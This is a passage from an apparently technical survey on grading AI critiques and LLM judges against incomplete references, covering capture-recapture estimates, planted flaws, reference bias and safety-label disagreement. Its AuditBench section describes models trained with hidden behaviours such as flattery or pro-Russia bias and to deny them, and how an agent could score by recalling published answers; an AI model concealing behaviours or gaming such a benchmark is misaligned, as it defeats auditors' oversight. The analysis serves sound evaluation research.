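None of the three schemes ranks the best critic first. The union favours the critic that repeats the third reviewer's mistake. Best match rewards a critic for resembling one reviewer, so a critic that finds a second real flaw scores lower. The agreement rule gives no credit for the symbolic link because only one person noticed it.

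A union of reviewers' lists also gets less accurate as it grows. Suppose a paper has 31 flaws, and each reviewer independently lists eight of them plus two false points that nobody else makes. One list is 20% false, the union of three is 25% false, and the union of eight is 36% false, because reviewers increasingly repeat each other's true points while every false point is new. A longer list also makes it more likely that a critic's false points will match something on it by accident.

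The natural fix is to filter flawed points out of the union. In *Training Language Models to Critique with Multi-Agent Feedback*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had four language models criticise the same answer separately, because reading another model's critique had easily swayed them in an early trial. GPT-4 then sorted every point into one of seven quality categories and wrote a merged critique without the flawed points. But GPT-4 was also one of the four critics, so it may have preferred the points it would have made itself. For PeerReview Bench, Kim and colleagues had scientists do the filtering, which is more trustworthy but much more expensive.

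Requiring reviewers to agree is an easy way to filter points, but it removes many valid ones. If three reviewers each independently find 25.8% of the flaws, together they find 59%, but only 17% are found by at least two of them. Requiring agreement would therefore discard 72% of the true points they found. Weighting points by the number of reviewers who raised them is less strict, but it still gives the least credit for the flaws that are hardest to notice.

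AI reviewers can also agree on something false. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), which describes a system for finding software defects with AI agents, reports that more than 80 agents unanimously endorsed a vulnerability that did not exist. The system now assigns some agents to try to disprove each finding and requires a practical test before accepting it.

### How many reviewers it takes

If each reviewer finds a share $p$ of the flaws, independently of the others, then $k$ reviewers together find

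$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

In Kim and colleagues' study, one human reviewer covered 25.8% of another's points. Using that figure for $p$ gives these results:

| Reviewers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of flaws found | 26% | 45% | 59% | 78% | 91% |

Even on these figures, a typical panel of three reviewers misses four flaws in ten. The calculation is also optimistic, because it assumes that a reviewer finds the same share of all flaws as of the points another reviewer raised, and those points are mostly the noticeable ones.

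### Estimating what everyone missed

Biologists have a similar problem when they count fish in a lake. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later catch a second batch. The share of marked fish in the second batch estimates the share of the whole population that they caught the first time. If two reviewers find $n_1$ and $n_2$ flaws and have $m$ in common, the same reasoning estimates the total number of flaws as

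$$N = \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m}$$

This method is called capture-recapture. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (2004) dates its use in software inspection to 1992. Estimating how many defects remain helps a team decide whether to inspect a document again.

With short lists, the estimate depends heavily on the matcher. Two reviewers with nine points each and two in common give an estimate of 40.5 flaws. If the matcher misses one of the two matches, the estimate doubles to 81. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) gives a standard variant, the Chapman estimate, that is less sensitive:

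$$N = \frac{(n_1 + 1)(n_2 + 1)}{m + 1} - 1$$

It gives 32 with two matches and 49 with one.

Flaws that are hard to find cause a more systematic error. Suppose a program has 100 flaws. Each reviewer has a 30% chance of finding each of 40 easy ones and a 5% chance of finding each of 60 hard ones. A reviewer then finds 15 flaws on average, and two reviewers have 3.75 in common. This is a quarter of each list, close to the overlap between human reviewers of *Nature*-family papers. Capture-recapture gives 15 × 15 / 3.75, or 60 flaws, when there are really 100. The coverage formula goes wrong for the same reason:

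| Reviewers | Coverage if every flaw had a 25% chance | Real coverage in this example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 15% |
| 3 | 58% | 35% |
| 8 | 90% | 58% |

The formula is off by about this much on real data. *When Does a Second Model Help?* planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work. One round of reviews by Claude Opus 4.6 found 56 of them and one by GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common. From these counts, the formula estimates a total of 102 errors, about a third too few. Together the two models found 85 errors, which is 83% of the estimated total but 57% of the actual total.

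Software researchers reached similar conclusions with human inspectors. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam explain in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* that inspections don't fully meet the assumptions of capture-recapture, so the method underestimates the remaining faults. They propose a correction based on past experience. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found no model accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. Most sets of reviews have fewer than four reviewers, so a benchmark builder should treat the estimate as a rough lower limit, if the matcher is reliable.

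### Why AI-written references add less

A benchmark builder could cheaply generate eight AI reviews, but AI reviewers repeat each other far more than people do, as the previous section reported. In the capture-recapture formula, $m/(n_1 n_2)$ is the share of all pairs of points that match, so the estimated number of flaws is 1 divided by that share. The 3.4% that Kim and colleagues measured for two human reviewers gives an estimate of roughly 29 flaws per paper, while the 20.9% for two AI reviewers gives only about five.

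The human figure is very uncertain, and the limit of five points per paper probably pushed the AI reviewers towards the same prominent flaws. But five points is clearly too few, since the human reviewers averaged 8.8 each and shared few of them. Anyone who used the overlap between AI reviews to judge whether a reference was complete would stop adding to it far too early.

The results for whole panels are easier to interpret. One AI reviewer covered 26.9% of the points human reviewers raised, so three would have covered 61% if they were independent. They covered 46%, about what two independent reviewers would. Among the human points that experts rated fully positive, one AI reviewer covered 36% and three covered 59%, again equivalent to two independent reviewers. Some flaws are hard to find, which explains part of this shortfall and would lower a human panel's coverage too.

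Using models from different developers helps somewhat. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, repeated sessions with the same model shared 52–62% of their findings, while sessions with different models shared 37–46%. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 matched 57% of the planted errors, while two reviews by Claude matched 43%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so much of the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being the stronger reviewer.

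### Pooling the critics' own findings

Search engine researchers have long built references from the output of the systems they are testing. At TREC, a yearly evaluation run by the US standards agency NIST, many systems answer the same queries. The organisers merge the top results from each system into a pool, and people judge the relevance of every document in it. Documents outside the pool count as irrelevant.

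For critiques, the grader would pool the points from all the critics and have experts check each one against the work. If only one critic pointed out the symbolic link, that critic would get credit because an expert would confirm the flaw. Precision would no longer depend on what earlier reviewers noticed. Recall would still be measured only against the flaws that at least one critic found.

The penalty for valid points missing from the reference returns when someone tests a new critic, because nobody has judged the points that only it makes. Search researchers measure this effect by removing from the pool the documents that only one system contributed, then scoring that system again. Suppose a critic made ten valid points, four of which no other critic made. If it had been tested as a newcomer, its precision would have been 0.6 instead of 1. Some search metrics ignore unjudged documents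 instead of counting them as irrelevant, but doing this for critiques would let a critic add any number of false points without lowering its score. Judging each newcomer's unmatched points and adding the valid ones to the pool is reliable, but experts must be paid again for every new critic.

When a pool has only one contributor, scoring that contributor against it is circular. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) compares the security holes that AI models find with those reported by Snyk Code, a commercial scanner. Snyk Code scores 100% in all 17 categories because it defines the reference. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% on SQL injection and 0% on cross-site request forgery. These scores measure agreement with the scanner, so a model gets no credit for finding a hole the scanner missed.

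### Planted flaws

When an experimenter plants a flaw, there should be no doubt that it is real, and the number of planted flaws gives recall a fixed denominator. But the work may also contain flaws that nobody planted.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* used AI-written programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. Average precision ranged from 21% to 35% across the ten test conditions, but this counts reports of real defects that were there before the planting as false positives. Nobody knows how much higher precision would be if those reports counted as correct.

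The automatic matcher also introduces errors. It awards three points when a finding has the same line number as a planted error, and two points are enough for a match. A reviewer can therefore get credit for the planted error by complaining about something else on that line. The same complaint on a line with no planted error nearby would probably count as a false positive.

Planting one flaw can also create another by accident. Xue (2026), in *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation*, tested AI auditors on the records of simulated trading agents. One rule limits any holding to 35% of the portfolio, and another requires a record of any change between the holding an agent intended and the one approved. Suppose the log shows an intended and approved holding of 56%, which breaks the limit. Changing the intended holding to 28% breaks the second rule as well, because the log has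 no record of the change. Xue's original answer key listed only one violation in such cases, so an auditor that reported the unrecorded change lost marks for a valid finding.

Xue had first attributed the auditors' lower recall on these tasks to a preference for a different reading of the same step. The new version accepts a task only if two separately written programs find exactly the violations on the answer key. This makes the key complete, but only for the four rules in each domain, and few real reviews have standards that a program can check completely.

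Planted flaws may also be easier or harder to find than natural ones. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* describes older experiments in which Briand and colleagues reduced this problem by putting 15 to 29 real defects back into requirements documents. People had made these defects while writing the documents or had discovered them later in development.

### Ten guesses in AuditBench

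Alignment auditing, the search for hidden or unintended behaviour in an AI model, can use planted flaws too. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One model flatters every user, and another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. An AI agent questions a model, sometimes with extra tools, and tries to identify its hidden behaviour.

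The agent may submit up to ten predictions. A language model compares them with the true behaviour and records a success if any of them captures it. Wrong predictions carry no penalty, and the instructions encourage the agent to submit close to ten if it has enough plausible candidates.

The agent can't succeed by listing everything it can think of, because it has to cut its list to ten before grading and the judge rejects vague predictions such as "the model is biased". Its instructions are to name the specific behaviour and what triggers it.

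These rules work only while the agent doesn't know the possible answers. The researchers have published all 14 behaviours. An agent that had learned them could submit any ten without questioning the model, and would succeed on 71% of the models. The best tool in the paper succeeded on 58%, and an agent with only ordinary chat succeeded on 35.5%. Future tests would need new behaviours or a much lower limit on predictions.

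The benchmark is more lenient than the planted-error study toward valid findings that differ from the reference. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove oddities that the original model already had, and they acknowledge that an agent may find these instead. Such a finding earns no credit and is not penalized, though it takes effort and uses up one of the ten places.

This is a reasonable way to compare tools, since every agent has the same limit, but it does not measure how many false accusations an agent makes. One tool altered the model's internal activity to make it more honest, and the altered model often confessed to faults it didn't have. Agents wasted time on these false leads, and their success rate fell to 22.3%. If an agent had followed the same leads and still named the right behaviour, its false accusations would not have affected its score.

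### Reporting recall alone

If the reference is incomplete, a researcher can report recall but not precision, as Luo and colleagues did in their study of coding agents' records. They argue that a comment missing from the reference may still be valid, so counting it as false would make the precision score misleading.

Luo and colleagues also report the number of comments, so readers can easily check whether reviewers raised their recall just by commenting more. The table gives totals across their six combinations of coding model and review tool.

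| What the reviewer received besides the code | Comments | Reference comments matched |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,945 | 428 |
| The messages from the agent's record | 1,890 | 545 |
| The full record, organised into a map of questions | 1,994 | 574 |

Reviewers with the messages matched 27% more of the reference while writing slightly fewer comments, so the improvement did not come from writing more comments. The counts don't show how many of the unmatched comments were true.

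Leaving out precision also doesn't correct false entries in the reference. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the reference comments by comparing each program with a known solution. Luo and colleagues tested this procedure by having GPT-5.5 compare the first and final versions of human-written code changes, and its comments recovered 81% of what human reviewers had said. In that test, the final version was a revision of the first, but in the main experiment the known solution is a separate program, which Luo and colleagues acknowledge may represent only one valid design. A reviewer can therefore lose recall by rightly accepting a different design.

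PeerReview Bench shows that systems with similar recall can differ widely in how many poor points they make. Kim and colleagues compared OpenAIReview, a public reviewing tool, with their own system running GPT-5.4. OpenAIReview recalled 41% of the good human points and the other system 42%. But OpenAIReview made 18.6 points per paper, of which an AI judge rated 58% fully positive, while the other system made 7.4, of which the judge rated 95% fully positive. By that estimate, an author would have to read about eight poor points from OpenAIReview and almost none from the other system. The real gap may be smaller, because the AI judge seems to overrate some models. It rated 89% of GPT-5.2's points fully positive, whereas the scientists in the main study rated 60% that way.

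Xue could measure false alarms more directly, because 100 of the 300 tasks contained no violation of the stated rules. Another 100 contained one violation, and the remaining 100 contained two.

| | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Named both violations, out of 100 tasks with two | 78 | 23 |
| Reported a violation, out of 100 clean tasks | 98 | 45 |
| Share of all findings that were correct | 15% | 20% |
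| Gave exactly the right list, out of 300 tasks | 29 | 108 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro would look far better on recall alone, even though it flagged nearly every clean record. Clean tasks are a useful check for any recall-only benchmark, but someone has to make sure they are clean.

Leaving out recall is just as misleading. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) tests code reviewers on changes that each have one known defect, and reports both the share of defects found (recall) and the share of comments that are useful. Gemini Code Assist's comments were useful 78% of the time, but it found only 8.1% of the defects. The paper also warns that AI judges grade differently, so a fair comparison must use the same judge for every reviewer.

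## Judges with and without a reference

A judge can use a reference as an answer key and check only whether a critique agrees with it. It can also use the reference as evidence, weighing it together with the work under review to decide whether the critique is right. Suppose the reference for the file function lists only the neighbouring directory, and a critic reports only the symbolic link. A judge using the reference as an answer key should give no credit, while one using it as evidence should read the code, see that `abspath` doesn't follow links, and give credit.

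Most experiments on how references affect judges use answers to questions, not critiques, so the results carry over only in part.

### What judges miss without a reference

For *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025), financial professionals wrote 160 questions with full worked answers. One question is about how a two-year telephone lease affects a company's accounts. The researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an existing benchmark whose reference answers they corrected. Six language models answered all 200 questions, and three annotators marked each of the 1,200 responses. A response with any mistake counted as incorrect. The researchers dropped the 14% of responses on which the annotators reached no clear verdict.

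Five of the models then judged the responses with no reference, with an answer the judge had written, or with the human-written answer. The table shows how well three of these models agreed with the experts when grading one response at a time. The measure is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Judge | Could it answer the question itself? | No reference | Own answer | Human answer |
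|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Yes | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | No | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

Without a reference, the judges did little better than chance on questions they had got wrong. Having the judge write its own answer first helped little, presumably because it then compared the response with its own mistake. With a human answer as the reference, even the small Qwen model agreed with the experts more than GPT-4o did without one.

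The reference has to be correct, but a person doesn't have to write it. On the questions GPT-4o could answer, the judges' average agreement was 0.69 when they had human references, 0.61 when they had GPT-4o answers that experts had confirmed, and 0.46 when they had no reference. Agreement fell to 0.21 when the researchers edited the references to make them wrong. References can also contain unintended errors. GPT-4 wrote the original references for the 40 MT-Bench questions, and 15 of those references were wrong or used invalid reasoning.

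The study probably overstates the benefit of human references somewhat, because the annotators saw the same references when they marked the responses. The questions also had one right answer by design, so a response that contradicted a correct reference was wrong, whereas two critiques can differ completely and both be right.

Judges without a reference often give too much credit to wrong answers. Chalamalasetti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, found this in experiments in three languages. In some settings, adding the reference reversed as many as 85% of a judge's verdicts. In a subset compared with human annotations, the changes generally brought the judge closer to the human verdict.

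But judges without a reference aren't always generous. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had a judge check answers to factual questions without the source material. It flagged 20% of the correct answers when it saw only the answer, and 54% when it also saw the question. Their explanation is that the question prompted the judge to think of its own answer, which it then used as a reference. This is plausible but uncertain, because the two prompts also differed in wording.

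### When the reference gets too much weight

Kumar and colleagues also tested a case where the reference is one good answer among many. Their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, looked for errors in 310 news summaries with 320 sentences that contained an error and 312 that didn't. It received the article, a human-written reference summary, both or neither. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of errors flagged and the share of correct sentences left alone, so guessing gives 0.5.

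| What the judge saw besides the summary | Correct sentences flagged as errors | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 0.565 |
| The article | 31% | 0.769 |
| The reference summary | 85% | 0.552 |
| The article and the reference summary | 70% | 0.618 |

Giving the judge a good reference summary along with the article more than doubled its false alarms. A summary leaves out most of an article, so a true sentence in one summary often has no support in another. The judge apparently treated such sentences as errors, even though it could have found support for them in the article. Kumar and colleagues suggest that comparing two short texts is easier than searching a long one, but they didn't test this explanation. The experiment covers one dataset and one judge, though two repeat runs gave almost the same results.

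The reference helped on factual questions with one right answer. Balanced accuracy was 0.919 with the reference answer alone, 0.852 with the source material and 0.645 with neither. Kumar and colleagues conclude that a reference helps when it gives the only acceptable answer and harms when it gives one of many. A list of flaws that one reviewer happened to notice resembles the summary much more than the factual answer. A judge that has both the code and the list may reject the point about the symbolic link because the list omits it.

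In *Curse of Knowledge*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) use the term "solution fixation bias" for a judge's tendency to penalise valid solutions that differ from the reference. To test several such biases, they had a language model rewrite the worse response in each of 1,056 pairs to share features of the reference answer, and told it to preserve the response's meaning. On the original pairs, a reference raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy at picking the better response from 69.2% to 74.0%. On the rewritten pairs, the reference lowered its accuracy by 1.7 points.

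A harder set of 400 examples covered olympiad mathematics, creative writing and role-play. In mathematics, a rewrite succeeded if the judge had located an error in the original but did not locate one in the rewrite. In creative writing and role-play, it succeeded if the score rose by a set amount. Rewrites aimed at solution fixation succeeded more than 45% of the time against QwQ-32B, a reasoning model. Li and colleagues found reasoning models more vulnerable in general.

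These tests measure undeserved credit for resembling the reference. We can infer from them that a sound answer that doesn't resemble it is penalized, but the summary experiment shows this more directly. Some of the successes may also be due to chance, because a judge that varies from run to run will sometimes miss an error it found the first time.

### When the judge overrides the reference

Judges can also give the reference too little weight. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) took questions from four datasets and replaced the true reference answer with a false one. For a question about a goalkeeper, for example, they replaced Gianluigi Buffon with either Jens Lehmann, a plausible alternative, or Joyce John II, who isn't a footballer. Thirteen judges then graded a response that gave the true answer and a response that gave the false answer in the new reference.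 The instructions defined correctness as agreement with the reference, so the judges should have accepted the false answer and rejected the true one.

A judge that rejected both responses would score 50% on this test, and one that relied on accurate knowledge instead of the reference would score 0%. These are the results on SciQ, a set of science questions.

| Judge | True reference | Random false reference | Plausible false reference |
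|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 78.8% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 77.1% |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 98.1% |

The true-reference column comes from the random-swap test. The plausible-swap test used its own baseline, which was between 91.7% and 99.4% for these judges. Llama's 36.2% leaves 63.8 points of error, and rejecting every false answer could account for only 50 of them. Llama must therefore have accepted at least 28% of the true answers even though the reference contradicted them.

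The drop in accuracy appears to come from what the judge already knows. It almost disappeared when the researchers used the judge's own mistaken answer as the false reference, and it was larger for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly. More forceful instructions reduced GPT-4o's drop on SciQ with random references from 48.7 points to 34.1, but asking the model to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.2.

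Lee and colleagues conclude that even strong judges share the problem and that larger models don't solve it. But GPT-5 lost no more than 2.8 points in any test, which suggests otherwise. The reasoning version of Qwen3 30B also did far better than the ordinary version. Training a model to reason may help even though asking GPT-4o to reason did not.

To get a perfect score on this test, a judge must mark true answers wrong whenever the reference is wrong. That is the right behaviour in an experiment, because the instructions require it, but it can penalise a sound critic when the judge is grading critiques. If the reference for the file function wrongly lists the `..` path, a judge that follows the reference rewards a critic for repeating the mistake, while a judge that knows how `abspath` works would not. But if the reference correctly lists the symbolic link and the judge wrongly assumes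 that `abspath` follows links, the judge will mark down a good critic if it overrides the reference.

Which of these happens more often depends on who makes more mistakes. Suppose a reference entry is wrong with probability $a$, and the judge's own view is wrong with probability $b$, independently. By overriding the reference, the judge corrects an error with probability $a(1-b)$ and introduces one with probability $b(1-a)$. Overriding helps only if

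$$a(1-b) > b(1-a), \quad \text{which simplifies to} \quad a > b$$

If the reference is wrong 5% of the time and the judge is wrong 20% of the time, overriding the reference corrects 4 verdicts in 100 and spoils 19. If the reference is wrong 37.5% of the time, which is the share of GPT-4's MT-Bench references that were flawed, overriding it corrects 30 and spoils 12 or 13. The real gain would be smaller, because some of those flawed references had the right final answer. A judge can't easily tell whether overriding would help, because it is most likely to be wrong on the questions where it most needs the reference. It is safer for the judge to report the conflict so that a person can check it.

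### Trusting a match and checking a mismatch

The calculation concerns wrong entries, but references fail more often by leaving things out. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, had annotators fact-check a sample of short answers that a benchmark had graded against lists of acceptable answers. They estimate that about 30% of the answers the benchmark marked wrong were correct, while about 4% of those it marked correct were wrong.

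They built a grader, FactForm, around this difference. If an answer matches the reference, it gets full credit unless it also contains a serious factual error. If it doesn't match, the judge consults a note that a language model prepared from Wikipedia. The model searches using only the question, so the answer can't influence which evidence it finds. If the note doesn't settle the matter, the judge relies on its own knowledge, and even a confident "correct" then earns only 0.75.

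Feng and colleagues compared FactForm with other graders on 384 newly labelled answers. The strongest competitor was a judge that saw only the reference list. FactForm was more accurate overall, deducting an average of 0.082 points from correct answers, compared with 0.198 for the judge. But it gave wrong answers more credit, an average of 0.073 points compared with the judge's 0.027.

Checking mismatches makes sense for critiques too. Trusting matches is riskier for critiques than for short factual answers, which are nearly always right when they match a reference list. A criticism may match a human reviewer's and still be wrong. In Kim and colleagues' study of scientific reviews, matched AI points were correct barely more often than unmatched ones. Unless experts have filtered the reference, a judge should check both matched and unmatched points.

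### Checking each point against the work

A judge can also decide without a reference whether each point is true of the work. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested this on feedback about 366 faulty Python programs written by secondary school students. Fourteen language models wrote feedback on each program, and the same fourteen judged whether each item of feedback was valid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models. Labelling the feedback from five of those models took about 200 hours.

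Most judges accepted at least 96% of the valid items, so they rarely rejected a sound point for being unexpected. But they typically rejected less than 25% of the invalid ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the most invalid items, 53.5%, but also rejected 16% of the valid ones.

High overall accuracy can hide this weakness. Only about 7.5% of the items were invalid, so a judge that accepts 96% of the valid items and rejects 25% of the invalid ones agrees with the experts 91% of the time, which is less than the 92.5% it would get by accepting everything.

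The formula for an imperfect matcher also gives the share of a critic's points that a judge accepts, if $s$ is the share of valid points the judge accepts and $t$ is the share of invalid points it rejects. Here are the results for Critics A and B from earlier.

| | Critic A | Critic B |
|---|---|---|
| True precision | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Apparent precision against the short reference | 0.30 | 0.40 |
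| Share accepted by a judge with $s = 0.96$ and $t = 0.25$ | 0.94 | 0.86 |

Unlike the short reference, the lenient judge ranks the critics correctly. But it shrinks the gap between the critics from 0.40 to 0.08, and its scores would mislead anyone who wanted to know how many false points to expect. The ranking is also fragile, because B would overtake A if B's false points were persuasive enough for the judge to accept 92% of them instead of 75%.

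Jain and colleagues tried two remedies. The first rejected an item whenever at least four of the fourteen judges called it invalid. This rejected 31% of the invalid items, compared with 19% for a majority vote. The second used the expert labels to estimate each judge's error rates and correct for them. With labels for five models' feedback, this correction estimated a model's precision to within 1.2 percentage points. It assumes that a judge's error rates are the same for every critic, which was not true in Fiedler's data.

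The newest of these judges are from 2025, and later models may reject more false points. But the leniency has not disappeared, since the AI judge in PeerReview Bench also seemed to overrate GPT-5.2's points.

Another problem with asking the judge for one overall score instead of a verdict on each point is that the score can change when the judge rates the same response again. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had 12 judges rate responses to 5,000 prompts, ten times each, without a reference. The responses were ordinary chatbot answers, not critiques. The most consistent judges gave their most frequent score in only 70–80% of runs, and the least consistent in 40–50%.

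The scores were also too high and too close together. On a ten-point scale, some judges gave average scores of 7 to 8 for responses that a preference dataset listed as the worse of two. On a five-point scale, Llama 70B scored the better response higher in 50% of pairs and gave both the same score in about 43%. Such a judge would often fail to distinguish a critic that found two flaws from one that found three.

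Girrbach and colleagues reduced both problems by averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. If the judge assigns a probability of 0.6 to a score of 8 and 0.4 to a score of 7, the rating is 7.6. This produces the same rating every time and fewer ties, and it improved average accuracy by up to five percentage points. It can't help if the judge assigns a high probability to the wrong score.

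Reliability also depends on the subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) found that judges without references recognised overt harms such as violence more reliably than unsafe financial advice.

### Grading a critique by the revision it leads to

The other way to grade without a reference critique is to see whether the critique improves the work. Tang and colleagues used this method in RealCritic because they distrusted grading by verdict. They had people rate critiques from CriticBench, an earlier benchmark that counts a critique as good if its verdict on the solution is correct.

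| | Verdict correct | Verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **High-quality critique** | 55.3% | 14.6% |
| **Low-quality critique** | 26.0% | 4.1% |

The verdict was misleading about the critique's quality in 41% of cases. Low-quality critiques had correct verdicts slightly more often than high-quality ones (86% vs. 79%).

RealCritic instead scores a model by the share of its corrected solutions that reach the right final answer. A critique can therefore earn credit for any observation that leads to that answer, even one nobody anticipated.

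But the score also depends on how good the reviser is. Suppose a critic writes useful critiques a share $v$ of the time. The reviser reaches the right answer with probability $u$ after a useful critique and $w$ after a useless one, so the critic's score is

$$v u + (1 - v) w$$

In this example, a weak reviser has $u = 0.30$ and $w = 0.10$, and a strong one has $u = 0.95$ and $w = 0.85$. Critic A writes useful critiques 90% of the time and Critic B 50% of the time.

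| | Weak reviser | Strong reviser |
|---|---|---|
| Critic A | 0.28 | 0.94 |
| Critic B | 0.20 | 0.90 |

A scores higher than B as long as both have the same reviser. Most of A's good critiques fail with the weak reviser because it can't carry them out, while most of B's useless critiques succeed with the strong reviser because it solves the problem without their help. In RealCritic, each model revises using its own critique, so if A were a weak problem solver and B a strong one, A would score 0.28 and B 0.90. Tang and colleagues recognised that a model might ignore the critique and solve the problem again, so they adjusted the prompt and added a check for this. But a model can still pass the check and benefit from knowing the answer.

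Kumar and colleagues measured some of these effects using instructions whose requirements a program can check. Two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, wrote 1,080 responses, then revised their own work after different kinds of feedback.

| Feedback | Requirements met |
|---|---|
| Before any revision | 84% |
| Only an instruction to revise | 87% |
| A perfect list of the failed requirements | 90% |
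| Criticism from a judge that couldn't see the instructions | 70% |

Even a perfect critique only reduced the share of unmet requirements from 16% to 10%, so a critic that found every failure would look mediocre. Half of that improvement also appeared when the models received no critique. A benchmark that grades revisions should therefore give every critic the same reviser and subtract what that reviser achieves without a critique.

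In the last row, false criticism led the models to damage sound work, which would lower the critic's score. This is an advantage of the method over a benchmark that reports only recall, which would not have penalised the false points. The penalty depends on the reviser, though, since one that recognises a false point can ignore it.

Deciding whether the revision is better still usually requires a reference. RealCritic compares final answers with known ones. Kumar and colleagues checked revisions with a program or an answer key, because a second AI judge might make the same mistakes as the judge that wrote the feedback and count them as improvements. For the file function, the equivalent would be a set of security tests. If the tests cover only a neighbouring directory, a critic whose advice fixes the symbolic link problem still gets no credit.

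The reference is at least easier to write. A maths problem has one final answer but many possible critiques, and a security test checks behaviour without prescribing what the critic should say. Tasks with no known answer or test, like reviewing a scientific paper, need something else, such as a record of what developers changed after a review.

### Recognising a point the judge would not have found

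Grading without a reference depends on the judge recognising valid points it wouldn't have raised itself. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges did badly on questions they couldn't answer, but this may not carry over to critiques. Their judges had to decide whether a whole response was right, which may require solving the problem, while a point in a critique usually makes one claim about one place. For example, a judge that has never thought of symbolic links can still check a point about them by creating one and running the function.

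A judge needs access to the relevant material to assess a critique. Kumar and colleagues gave three judges, whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17, the same 1,100 factual claims to check. The judges' balanced accuracy was between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source documents, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them. Showing a judge the source improved accuracy far more than paying for a more expensive judge. A judge of code reviews should likewise have the code and a way to run it, and a judge of peer reviews should have the paper and its supplementary files.

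Feng and colleagues provide more direct evidence that independent facts help. They tested judges on 26 correct answers that were missing from the reference lists. Judges that saw only the lists gave these answers average scores of 0.29 to 0.34, while judges that also had retrieved facts gave them 0.65 to 0.78. The judges with retrieved facts recognised most of the answers that the others rejected, though they still withheld some credit.

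Some valid points are hard to recognise even when the judge has the full work. To check a complaint that a paper never tests an alternative explanation, the judge must read the whole paper and know which alternatives are serious. The physicist who dismissed GPT-5.2's request for more documentation relied on a norm that the paper doesn't state. When the judge can neither test a claim nor find the facts that would settle it, its approval mostly reflects how plausible the claim sounds, so a specialist has to decide.

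## Safety judgments with more than one defensible answer

When a critic finds a flaw that the reference omits, both can be right, and the grader can add the flaw to the list. But if the label is "unsafe" and a judge answers "safe", the two verdicts contradict each other, and under a single clear standard one of them is wrong. A judge can also easily match the label by luck, because there are only two or three possible answers.

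Some standards allow two defensible verdicts on the same item. Suppose 20 of 100 test items are contested like this, and the reference labels each with only one verdict. Judge P gives a defensible verdict on every item but matches the label on only half of the contested ones. Judge Q gets four of the 80 clear items wrong but happens to match the label on every contested one. P scores 90% and Q scores 96%, although only Q made any mistakes.

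### Three reasons for disagreement

In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) distinguish three sources of conflicting safety labels: a rater may misunderstand the task or carry it out badly, the policy's wording may be unclear, or raters may have different values. Only the last two can produce two defensible verdicts. If a rater misread the task, there is still one right answer, and the remedy is to correct whoever got it wrong, possibly the person who wrote the label.

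A verdict that differs because of the rater's values is valid only if the task lets raters apply their own standards. If a rater is told to apply a company's policy but uses her personal views instead, she hasn't answered the question she was asked.

Oesterling and colleagues looked for all three sources in DICES, a set of 350 conversations in which users try to provoke a chatbot. Each conversation has ratings from 123 people, who were supposed to judge only the chatbot's reply, and a label from safety experts. For each rater, they fitted a short list of rules that predict the rater's labels from features of the conversation, such as "the model changes the subject", and compared it with a list fitted to the experts' labels. Rules that appear only on the rater's list suggest why the rater disagreed with the experts.

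Some raters mistakenly called a reply unsafe because the user had said something harmful, even though the chatbot had responded safely. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. The experts labelled such replies safe, but Oesterling and colleagues think the objection has merit, because the policy doesn't settle whether changing the subject is enough. A third group objected to follow-up questions about harmful topics, which the policy doesn't clearly address either.

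The researchers also compared groups of raters. In one conversation, a user argues that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice. The chatbot later talks warmly about the wonders of nature and asks whether the user has seen Mount Everest. Most Millennial raters called this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. In another conversation, the chatbot seems to recommend tea for a cough, and raters with a college degree objected more than those whose education ended with high school. Oesterling and colleagues don't claim that age or education causes these differences.

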